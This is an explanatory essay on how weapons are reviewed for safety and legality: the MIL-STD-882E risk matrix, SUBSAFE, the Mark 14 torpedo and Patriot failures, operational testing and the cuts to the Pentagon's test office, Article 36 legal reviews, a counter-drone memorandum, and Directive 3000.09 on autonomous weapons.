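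An official must sign for any risk that remains. Under the department's long-standing rules, a programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. A Serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a High risk goes to the service's top acquisition official. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the troops who will use the weapon must also agree. Programme managers therefore have a reason to fix a hazard rated Serious or High, since otherwise they must explain it to a superior.

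### One hazard through the matrix

The invented rocket truck's "hold" command stopped new launch orders but left a waiting one in place. A rocket that launches after the commander has pressed "hold" could kill friendly troops, so the hazard's severity is catastrophic. If analysts estimate a one-in-500 chance of this happening over a truck's life, its probability is rated occasional, and the two ratings together make the risk High.

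The programme manager could propose a warning label and an extra hour of training, but those are at the bottom of the list. The engineers instead correct the software so that "hold" also cancels waiting orders. The analysts now estimate the probability of the accident at one in 20,000. The severity stays the same because the accident would be just as deadly, but the probability falls to remote and the risk to Serious. The programme executive officer has to decide whether to accept that risk. To lower it to Medium, the analysts would need to justify a probability below one in a million.

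The executive officer should ask how many trucks the army is buying. If the chance is one in 20,000 per truck, a fleet of 500 has roughly a one-in-40 chance of at least one such accident. The matrix is also coarse. The remote row runs from one in 1,000 to one in a million, so an engineer could make an accident a hundred times less likely without changing its grade. The top severity category, catastrophic, covers both a single death and the loss of a city. A nuclear detonation with a chance just under one in a million would count as a Medium risk that a programme manager could accept, which is one good reason for nuclear weapons to have their own criteria.

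### Grading software by what it controls

The estimate of one in 20,000 was also rather generous to the software. Nobody has a history of failures from which to calculate how often new code will go wrong, so the standard grades software differently, by how much control it has and what could stop it:

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely |
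| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act; or shows a warning on which an operator must act at once |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or has independent backups |
| 4. Influential | Gives safety information that an operator may use in a decision |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no part in the hazard |

Directive 3000.09 uses "autonomous" for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, but the word means something different here. Code that opens a fuel valve can be in category 1 even though it has nothing to do with targets.

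The category and the severity together determine how much work the developers must do. The launch software is in category 1 because, once the truck's crew have turned the key and raised the rail, nothing further can stop a waiting order from launching the rocket. Because the hazard is catastrophic, the developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If they skip any of this, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. For category 4 software with the same severity, they must analyse the requirements and architecture and do the same testing, but they don't have to analyse the code.

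More analysis doesn't guarantee fewer faults, and a team could examine every line of the truck's code and still misunderstand what "hold" was supposed to do. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticizes MIL-STD-882E for giving little guidance on which remedies suit which level of risk, and suggests borrowing from a safety standard for cars. Contracts also need careful wording, because if one cites MIL-STD-882E without naming particular tasks, only two sections are mandatory, as EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* notes. The 2000 edition had left out the task descriptions, and both government and industry wanted them restored so they could be written into contracts, according to slides from NDIA.

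### SUBSAFE and the loss of the Thresher

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, focuses on evidence about each part rather than on a target probability. It began after USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear attack submarines, sank about 200 miles off Massachusetts on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, that the reactor had shut down, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to rise. The submarine sank until the water pressure crushed it.

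The Navy immediately limited how deep its other submarines could go, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains its ships. It then reviewed their designs and specifications, and in 1974 issued a manual of certification requirements. *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) describes the aim as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover if it doesn't.

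The programme covers the hull, the pipes and fittings exposed to sea pressure, and the equipment a crew needs to surface in an emergency. For each of these parts, the shipyard must keep what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a chemical analysis of the metal or the inspection record of a weld. If the record is missing, inspectors treat the part as uncertified, even if it looks perfect. Officials certify a new submarine before its first sea trials. If workers later open a certified joint, they must document the work and prove that they restored the joint. Auditors check the yards and the ships. The manager responsible for delivering a submarine on time can't waive a technical requirement without the agreement of a separate technical authority.

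Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the SUBSAFE programme's oversight committee, writes that the Navy lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines in the programme's first 50 years. USS Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard, but the Navy had not certified it. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 16 losses to one over a similar period.

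It is harder to say how much of the improvement SUBSAFE caused, because over the same decades the Navy also replaced its older diesel boats, improved its training and learned from nuclear propulsion. The record can't prove that the risk is very low either. If certified submarines had served for 5,000 submarine-years without a loss (a round number for illustration), the 3/n rule would put the upper bound at about one loss in 1,700 submarine-years. The record also covers only the dangers that SUBSAFE addresses, so it doesn't count USS Miami, which the Navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set fire to it in dry dock in 2012.

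### How requirements go wrong

The choice of explosive for the W88 didn't break any rule. A 1983 agreement required new nuclear weapons to use insensitive explosive unless design or operational needs ruled it out, and the Navy had an operational need. An exception this broad works as a permanent waiver. The people judging such exceptions often weren't independent. The Drell panel noted that the service that would use a weapon always chaired the two groups reviewing its safety, and that most of their members usually reported to that service. An officer who objected might have been risking his career.

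Confident risk estimates can also rest on little evidence. In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of accidentally detonating one of the new weapons "approaches zero". In the mid-1970s a formal review found that, for some kinds of accident, nobody could calculate the probability for any weapon in the stockpile, or even say how unsafe a weapon was. SUBSAFE guards against this by requiring records, but only if people keep them honestly. For decades a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for steel castings that went into Navy submarines; she pleaded guilty in 2021.

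Keeping forces ready for war can undermine a safety requirement even when everyone complies with it. Walske's requirement limited the chance of a detonation in each accident, but not the number of accidents, which depended on how many armed bombers were in the air. Strategic Air Command wanted them airborne so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Ending the flights in 1968 may have done more for safety in the following years than any new switch, since most of the stockpile still had the old ones. According to the Drell panel, no accident spread plutonium from an American weapon between then and 1990.

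Replacing the old weapons took much longer. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, wrote to the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed retirement or modification. His staff took burned and crushed components to briefings to make the point, and some defence officials were furious. According to a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety manager, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed. Senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, there was time for more studies while better weapons gradually replaced the old ones.

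The SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that bombers carried while parked on alert, was one of the weapons that caused concern from 1974. The fear was that an engine fire, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, would spread plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The missile stayed on alert until June 1990, when the Air Force removed it after Sandia's directors had testified to Congress and the Washington Post had reported the danger.

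## Testing and legal review before a weapon is fielded

The US Air Force, which flew the SRAM-A missile, had strong reasons to keep its bombers armed. Two checks on a finished design are meant to involve people with less at stake. Someone other than the developer judges the operational test, and lawyers carry out the weapons review. Both usually come after the buyer has spent most of the development money, so officials in a hurry are tempted to shorten them.

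### A torpedo the Navy hardly ever exploded

The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14, a submarine torpedo that cost about $10,000. Because of the price, the Navy preferred to test torpedoes with dummy warheads and recover them. The Mark 14 had a new magnetic exploder, designed to detect a steel hull and detonate the warhead underneath it. Before the war, the Navy had tested an early version of the exploder on a real hull only twice, in 1926, and one of the two shots failed.

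The torpedo had three separate faults. One was that it ran about ten feet too deep, partly because the practice head used in trials was lighter than a real warhead. The depth recorder used in trials didn't reveal this, because the designers had mounted it where the flow of water distorted its readings in the same way as those of the torpedo's own depth sensor. This was a common-cause failure, in which both devices gave the same wrong reading.

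The magnetic exploder often fired too early or not at all, partly because the Earth's magnetic field in the Pacific differs from the field off New England, where the Navy had developed the exploder. As a backup, the torpedo carried a pin that should have set off the warhead on contact. The pin had worked in slower torpedoes, but at the Mark 14's speed a square hit jammed it.

Captains complained from the first weeks of the war, but the Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed the torpedo, tended to blame their aim. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired through a fishing net off Australia and measured the depth of the holes. The bureau confirmed the depth error that August. Once the depth was corrected, the exploder's failures became more obvious, and in June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off its magnetic feature. The firing pin was also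 faulty. In July the submarine Tinosa fired nine torpedoes at a stationary Japanese ship from a nearly perfect position, and none exploded. Sailors in Hawaii then dropped warheads with dummy loads from a crane onto steel plates, and about seven in ten failed when they landed squarely. Submarines got a better pin in September 1943, 21 months after Pearl Harbor.

A few live shots in peacetime would almost certainly have exposed the faulty pin. If seven square hits in ten fail, the chance that four in a row succeed is 0.3⁴, or under 1 percent, so the Navy could have found the fault for about $40,000 and an old hull. Tests of the real weapon are very good at finding gross faults like this one, though they can't prove that an accident has a one-in-a-million chance.

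### A test office outside the services

For decades after the war, the armed services still tested the weapons they wanted to buy and reported the results themselves. In Vietnam the Army's M16 rifle jammed in combat, partly because the Army had changed the type of gunpowder after choosing the rifle. The Sergeant York, or DIVAD (Divisional Air Defense), was designed to shoot down helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It had two guns on a tank chassis and a radar adapted from a fighter jet's. At a demonstration in 1982 it reportedly swung its guns towards the guests' stand.

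Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, and the Senate voted for it 91 to 5. A letter from Senator Warren's office to the Secretary of Defense (2026) names the M16 and DIVAD among the scandals that led to the office's creation. The director is a civilian who answers to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the service that wants the weapon. DIVAD continued until 1985, when more realistic tests showed that it improved too little on existing weapons to justify its cost. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion.

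For a major programme, US law sets out this order:

1. The director approves the plan for the operational test.
2. Typical troops try the weapon under realistic combat conditions. The manufacturer's staff can take part only in jobs they would also do in a war.
3. The director reports to the Secretary and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
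4. The programme may then go beyond low-rate production, the early batches that supply the testers and get the factory running.

A related law requires live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see whether the crew would survive, or fire a munition at a realistic target. Operational tests check more than whether the weapon meets its specification. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a group that campaigns against government waste, describes their aim as finding out whether the weapon will be useful in combat.

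The law requires a test and a report but doesn't require the weapon to pass, so the Secretary can read an unfavourable report and order full production anyway. Low-rate production can also grow very large. Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35 fighters by the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. The director's power is to make a bad result awkward to ignore, and that depends on having the staff to find it and on somebody outside the Pentagon reading about it.

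### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent the electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. Their equipment for contacting headquarters had not arrived, so they couldn't check with anyone who had a fuller picture of the air traffic. They believed a missile was coming for them and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

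The British board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world and nobody had narrowed them to those Iraq might own. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the computer. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the airmen.

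On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By most accounts a Patriot computer had falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, perhaps because nearby Patriot radars were interfering with each other. A headquarters told a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying them was enough to let the computer fire, and the missiles hit the F/A-18.

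In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's identification equipment, the poor links between its batteries and the rest of the air defences, and its largely automatic operation. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which a crew that hesitated would be killed, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying.

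The task force counted about 41,000 aircraft sorties and 60 Patriot units, which gave Patriot radars millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. If there were, say, two million chances, two fatal mistakes would be a rate of one in a million. Testers would have needed about three million encounters without a mistake to rule out a rate that high, far more than any test programme flies. A test range was also unlikely to have dozens of batteries close together, or a tired crew cut off from headquarters.

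Rarity doesn't excuse all of the failures, though, because testing had revealed some of the problems and the people who received the results had not acted on them. The task force noted that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who had tested the early Patriot interface, later wrote that operational testers had also seen the computer misclassify aircraft before the war, and that the Army had not properly fixed the problem.

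### The lawyers' questions

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon or way of fighting must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The duty also covers imported weapons, so a buyer can't simply rely on the seller's legal review.

Governments order the work in different ways, but reviewers typically go through these questions:

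1. Does a treaty or customary rule that binds the state ban this weapon outright, as with poison gas?
2. Would its normal use cause injury or suffering that serves no military purpose?
3. Can users aim it at a military target and limit its effects, or would it strike soldiers and civilians alike?
4. Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?
5. If no specific rule applies, would it offend the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience"?

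The last question comes from the Martens clause, which has been part of the laws of war since 1899. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon illegal. At each step, the reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. The review isn't meant to predict crimes such as a soldier murdering a prisoner with a lawful rifle.

Article 36 lets each state decide who reviews its weapons. Britain uses military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre, while Sweden has a standing committee that includes doctors and engineers as well as lawyers. Reviewers can clear a weapon, reject it, or clear it with restrictions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

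More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but only about 20 are known to review weapons regularly. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since the Protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews and most keep them secret. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how good the reviews are. No outside body inspects them, and the public almost never learns when a legal review has blocked a weapon.

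The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It still reviews weapons, under a Pentagon rule from 1974, three years before Article 36. Lawyers in each service ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. They do not treat the Protocol's environmental rule as binding. American practice is older and more regular than that of most states with a treaty duty, but it rests mainly on Pentagon policy, so a Secretary of Defense can change the procedure by memorandum.

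### When the weapon changes after approval

Testers and lawyers both approve a particular weapon for particular conditions. This works fairly well for rifles and shells, because later ones behave much like those examined and a person decides where to aim them. Machine-learning software that helps choose targets can behave differently in new surroundings, and its maker can change it quickly.

Suppose the army gives the invented rocket truck a new image classifier that picks out military vehicles for the crew to attack. On a desert range it mistakes an ambulance for a military truck once in 2,000 times, and the lawyers conclude that crews can aim the weapon well enough. In a town, where walls half hide the ambulances, it makes that mistake once in 50 times. The lawyers' conclusion doesn't apply there, even though the truck is the same. Whether such a weapon can distinguish civilians from soldiers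 depends partly on its error rates, so lawyers can't judge this without the testers' data.

The supplier then sends an update that lowers the share of wrong labels across all vehicles from 2 percent to 1 percent, which the engineers call an improvement. But the new training pictures included very few ambulances, and mistakes about ambulances have doubled, which a reviewer who saw only the average would miss when approving the update.

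Lawyers and engineers have proposed several remedies, most of which involve reviewing a weapon in stages. At the concept stage, lawyers ask whether any version of the weapon could be lawful and write conditions into its requirements, for instance that the crew must always be able to call off an attack. Before fielding, they look at test results and can limit their approval to deserts if nobody has tested the weapon in towns. After fielding, they review the weapon again if a change affects what it hits or how much harm it does. Engineers can also stop a weapon from learning in the field, so that the version used in combat is the one that passed review.

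Repeated reviews delay software updates, a drawback their supporters sometimes overlook. If the software changes every two weeks and a review takes three months, crews will always be fighting with old software. That can also kill people, as it did in 1991 at Dhahran, where a Patriot battery had not been patched. Presumably the level of review should depend on the change, with automatic tests for a corrected typing error and a full review for a new kind of target. Somebody then has to decide which changes are minor, and the developer, who usually knows the most about them, also has the strongest incentive to classify them all as minor.

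### Cuts at the American test office

The Pentagon cut the office that oversees operational tests while software was making these checks harder. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's reorganisation on 27 May 2025. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year.

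Reports differ on how deeply Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office because they count different things. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) compares the 94 people working there with a new limit of 46, including military staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a fall from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. The letter from Senator Warren's office puts the loss at about 74 percent of the staff and almost 80 percent of the budget. The office was back up to 45 civilian posts in January 2026. The cuts took the group that oversees land weapons from 19 posts to five, while the cyber group lost only one of its ten.

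GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the most careful account of the effects, found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know. Expertise in electronic warfare was particularly scarce. Hegseth had also ended all contractor support, so for about two months the office couldn't access test data stored by an outside research institute.

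The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO. Some removals were routine, because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled the programme. The fast "middle tier" programmes are more worrying. The law doesn't explicitly put them under the office's oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 of them in February 2026, and that the office's staff feared the services might use the middle tier route to avoid legally required tests.

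GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden defect because of the cuts. That is only mildly reassuring after one year, because weapons from the programmes that lost their overseers may not reach combat for several more years, and an office with fewer testers will also find fewer defects.

Outsiders can now see less of what the office finds. By the end of July 2026 it had removed its unclassified annual reports, including old ones, from its public website. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). That fear has some basis, since AI tools are good at combining scattered facts, but it is a weaker reason for withdrawing reports that had been public for years, because any serious adversary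 has presumably copied them.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. But the Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act would also require the office to make sure autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the House and Senate were still negotiating the final text in late November.

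### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In a memorandum on 28 September 2026, he applied this thinking to speeding up the use at American bases of weapons that shoot down, jam or otherwise stop drones.

The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints a Pentagon announcement on counter-drone weapons. Officials who approve these weapons must now treat delay as an operational risk. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish a weapons review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and share it with other parts of the department. If tests indicate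 a low or manageable risk, officials can give interim approval while the paperwork continues.

An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. ExecutiveGov adds that sensors and other equipment that isn't a weapon won't go through extensive legal review. The memorandum doesn't change the rules on when troops may fire, and it doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

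A corrected version followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that under the new version officials must record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and send finished legal reviews to the Pentagon's chief lawyer through the task force's legal adviser. The new version also omits a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel. A footnote mentions only the removal of references to that deputy, so it is unclear whether the fielding review has also been removed.

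### The case for speed

Drones are a growing problem for US military bases. Reported incursions rose from 230 in the year to September 2024 to about 420 in the following year (Breaking Defense, 2026), though better reporting could explain part of the rise. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general issued an advisory titled *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*.

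Approving officials also have an incentive to delay, because their signature ties them to a weapon that later hurts someone, while few people will blame them if a drone gets through during the year they spend deciding. The Pentagon's slow response to the request for MRAP trucks in Iraq shows how much harm a delay can do when nobody is held accountable for it. In Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026), the task force's spokesman says that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat." Requiring officials to record the harm that waiting could cause is a sensible correction.

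The limit on repeat reviews is also reasonable for a weapon that hasn't changed. If the Army has examined a radio jammer thoroughly, the Air Force will learn little by studying the same test data again. And the lawyers' 10-day deadline is less harsh than it sounds, because the 10 days start only when they have the necessary information.

### The case against

Border officials had already used a counter-drone weapon hurriedly in February 2026, when they fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon at what they took to be a drug cartel's drones near El Paso, Texas. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, and the aviation authority closed the airspace within 11 miles of the city's international airport. Lawmakers complained that the agencies had not coordinated. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that in March the task force and other agencies tested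 a laser in New Mexico to learn how to use such weapons safely, and that the task force then standardised its testing of counter-drone equipment.

A safety review of the laser itself might not have prevented this, since the laser apparently did what its operators wanted. They misidentified the target and fired close to a busy airport. But the incident shows why the meaning of "same use" in the memorandum matters. The same laser in the same configuration poses a quite different danger to other people beside a runway than on a remote desert range. An official under pressure to avoid delay could easily count both as the "same use".

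Reusing a review also carries over its mistakes. An independent second reviewer might catch a hazard that the first one missed, but if the second just accepts the first one's report, the hazard goes to every base that relies on that report. "Material change" can also be interpreted loosely, particularly for software, where a small edit can alter which objects a weapon treats as targets.

The memorandum may also replace one lopsided incentive with another, this time in favor of approval. A refusal now requires a signed explanation, but the Pentagon's announcement mentions no similar report for an approval that turns out badly. A lawyer who has little information on the ninth day therefore has a good reason to decide that it is sufficient. Interim approvals also rely on test results, which the downsized test office is less able to check.

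Delaying a weapon and rushing it into service both carry risks, and officials can weigh them only by estimating both in numbers. As an invented example, suppose a safety review would take three months, during which the bases could expect about 105 incursions at the recent rate. If one incursion in 10,000 were an attack that the new weapon would stop, and such an attack killed ten people on average, waiting would lead to about 0.1 expected deaths. Suppose also that the review had a one-in-20 chance of finding a serious fault, and that the fault, if nobody found it, had a one-in-100 chance of bringing down an airliner with 150 people aboard. Skipping the review would then lead to about 0.075 expected deaths. On these guesses, officials should skip the review, but if the chance of an attack were half as high, they should carry it out.

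Nobody has good values for such numbers yet. The task force is to collect hazard assessments as well as reports of delay. It could improve the guesses by also logging every false identification, near miss and fault that a review catches. If it logs only the delays, the next official will not see the problems that reviews catch and is likely to conclude that reviews aren't worth the delay.

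## Rules for buying and fielding military AI

In November 2012, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's special rules for weapons that choose their own targets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It adds to the ordinary tests and legal reviews and requires three senior officials to approve some weapons before development and again before fielding. In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. By then the Pentagon had clashed with an AI company over who decides how the military may use a model it has bought, a question the directive barely addresses.

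### What the directive tries to prevent

The directive aims to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Hitting the wrong target is an unintended engagement, but destroying the right tank can also be one if the missile does more damage to nearby houses than the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Failures include those caused by jamming, decoys, enemy hacking, confusing controls, operator error or a surprise on the battlefield, as well as by faulty code. Under this definition, a programme can't dismiss a misread screen as the sailor's fault, as the Navy first did after the USS John McCain collision.

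Programmes must "minimize" such failures, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. The directive doesn't specify that level, but it puts the under secretary for research in charge of overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 version, expected this to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon must be, according to his commentary *NOTEWORTHY*. But the directive itself contains nothing like the limit of one in a million per accident that American nuclear weapons have had since 1968.

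What a programme has to do depends partly on the weapon's category:

- An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but its operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track targets, suggest which to attack first, time the shot and steer itself in.

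A specific target group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, while "any tank of this model" is too broad. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the definition doesn't settle. A commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose or are choosing targets themselves.

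The same weapon can also fall into different categories depending on how the military uses it. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision on each target. The drone was therefore semi-autonomous in practice, but a change of settings and orders could make it autonomous. To cover such changes, the directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that requires senior approval without first getting it.

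### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". People often misread the directive as requiring a human to approve every attack.

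The Pentagon has never formally defined the phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was flexible on purpose, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile and so must exercise their judgment earlier, when they decide whether to switch the defences to automatic. A drone hunting vehicles near a town usually leaves more time. But the flexibility also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a weapon fails the standard, because there is no specific feature that a weapon must have.

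Other parts of the directive are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon without limits on both time and area. The controls must show the operator which actions the machine will take and which are left to people. Relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the technology.

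Scharre also noticed that one requirement had become softer. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, but in 2023 they only had to "provide sufficient confidence" that it would. The newer wording is also more realistic, because no affordable number of tests can rule out a rare failure.

The testing duties apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever buying route a programme takes. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and check that software changes haven't weakened any critical safety feature. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the design or the battlefield that call for more tests, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. Quick reprogramming helps correct mistakes, but it also makes it easier to change a weapon after testers have approved it.

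### Harm done before anyone can stop it

Limits on time and area also reduce the harm from mistakes that nobody foresaw. Scharre developed this point in a 2016 report for CNAS on operational risk. He argued that officials should consider how much damage an autonomous weapon could do before a human could intervene, as well as how likely it is to fail. If a fault makes weapons attack the wrong things, a rough estimate of the number of wrongful attacks is:

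weapons sharing the fault × attacks per hour by each weapon × hours until someone stops them

Suppose 40 rocket trucks have the same faulty software, each fires six rockets an hour, and commanders need half an hour to notice the fault and stop the firing. The trucks will launch 120 rockets at the wrong targets, compared with three if only one truck had the fault. Human crews make mistakes too, but 40 crews are unlikely to make the same one at the same moment. If each truck needed new permission after every rocket, and commanders noticed the fault before giving it, the trucks would launch 40 rockets instead of 120, though the fault would be just as likely to occur.

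The legal scholar Matthijs Maas used normal accidents theory to raise a similar concern. In a 2018 paper, *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*, he argued that even AI built for a narrow task often runs in competitive settings, in networks that are hard to understand and where errors can spread quickly, before anyone notices them. He thought some large failures were inevitable and wanted regulators to plan for them.

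High-reliability theorists would dispute that inevitability, but a buyer doesn't have to resolve the disagreement. Although nobody can measure the rate of unforeseen errors, a buyer can specify how many weapons receive an update at once, how many shots each may fire without new permission, and how quickly an operator must be able to stop them.

### The two reviews and the exemptions

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second, before fielding. At each review, all three officials have to approve. The first review covers the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. The second covers the test results, whether trained crews can understand and control the weapon,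 and whether somebody will monitor it in service.

Weapons intended for these uses don't need senior review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only materiel;
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that target only materiel;
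4. weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a radio jammer does.

The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or anything that isn't a weapon system.

"Materiel" means equipment rather than people, but much equipment carries people. In 2003 Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen whose aircraft the batteries' computers had classified as missiles. A weapon like Patriot would fit the second exemption today. There are good reasons to exempt such defences, since a crew under missile attack can't wait and militaries have long experience with them. But this type of weapon has already caused fatal unintended engagements, and under the exemption its safety depends heavily on ordinary testing.

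The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. According to Scharre, people previously had to be in the same place as a supervised weapon so that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. They can now supervise it over a network. The third exemption is new and, unlike the second, does not require the weapon to be responding to a sudden or massed attack.

### One drone through the flowchart

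Suppose the army wants the invented rocket truck to launch a small drone with a camera, an explosive charge and software trained to recognise vehicles. The maker offers two modes. In "strike" mode, the crew choose a particular column of tanks on a screen and the drone steers itself into one of them. In "hunt" mode, the crew draw a box five kilometres wide on a map, and the drone circles over it for up to 20 minutes and attacks the first armoured vehicle it recognises.

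The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. With only strike mode, the drone is semi-autonomous and doesn't need one. Adding hunt mode changes the answers:

- **Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or will the army use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?** No. It is a new weapon, and "armoured vehicle" is a general class of target.
- **Is it a supervised weapon that defends people on bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks?** No. The crew send it out to attack.
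- **Is it a supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels?** No.
- **Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel?** No. It explodes.

The drone therefore needs both reviews. At the first, officials would ask what it does if it finds no target within 20 minutes. It has to break off or ask the crew, so the maker might have it fly to an empty field and disarm itself. The officials would also ask how the design accounts for tractors and ambulances inside the box. At the second review, they would look for test results from the kinds of places where the army plans to use the drone. If they refuse approval, the army cannot field it.

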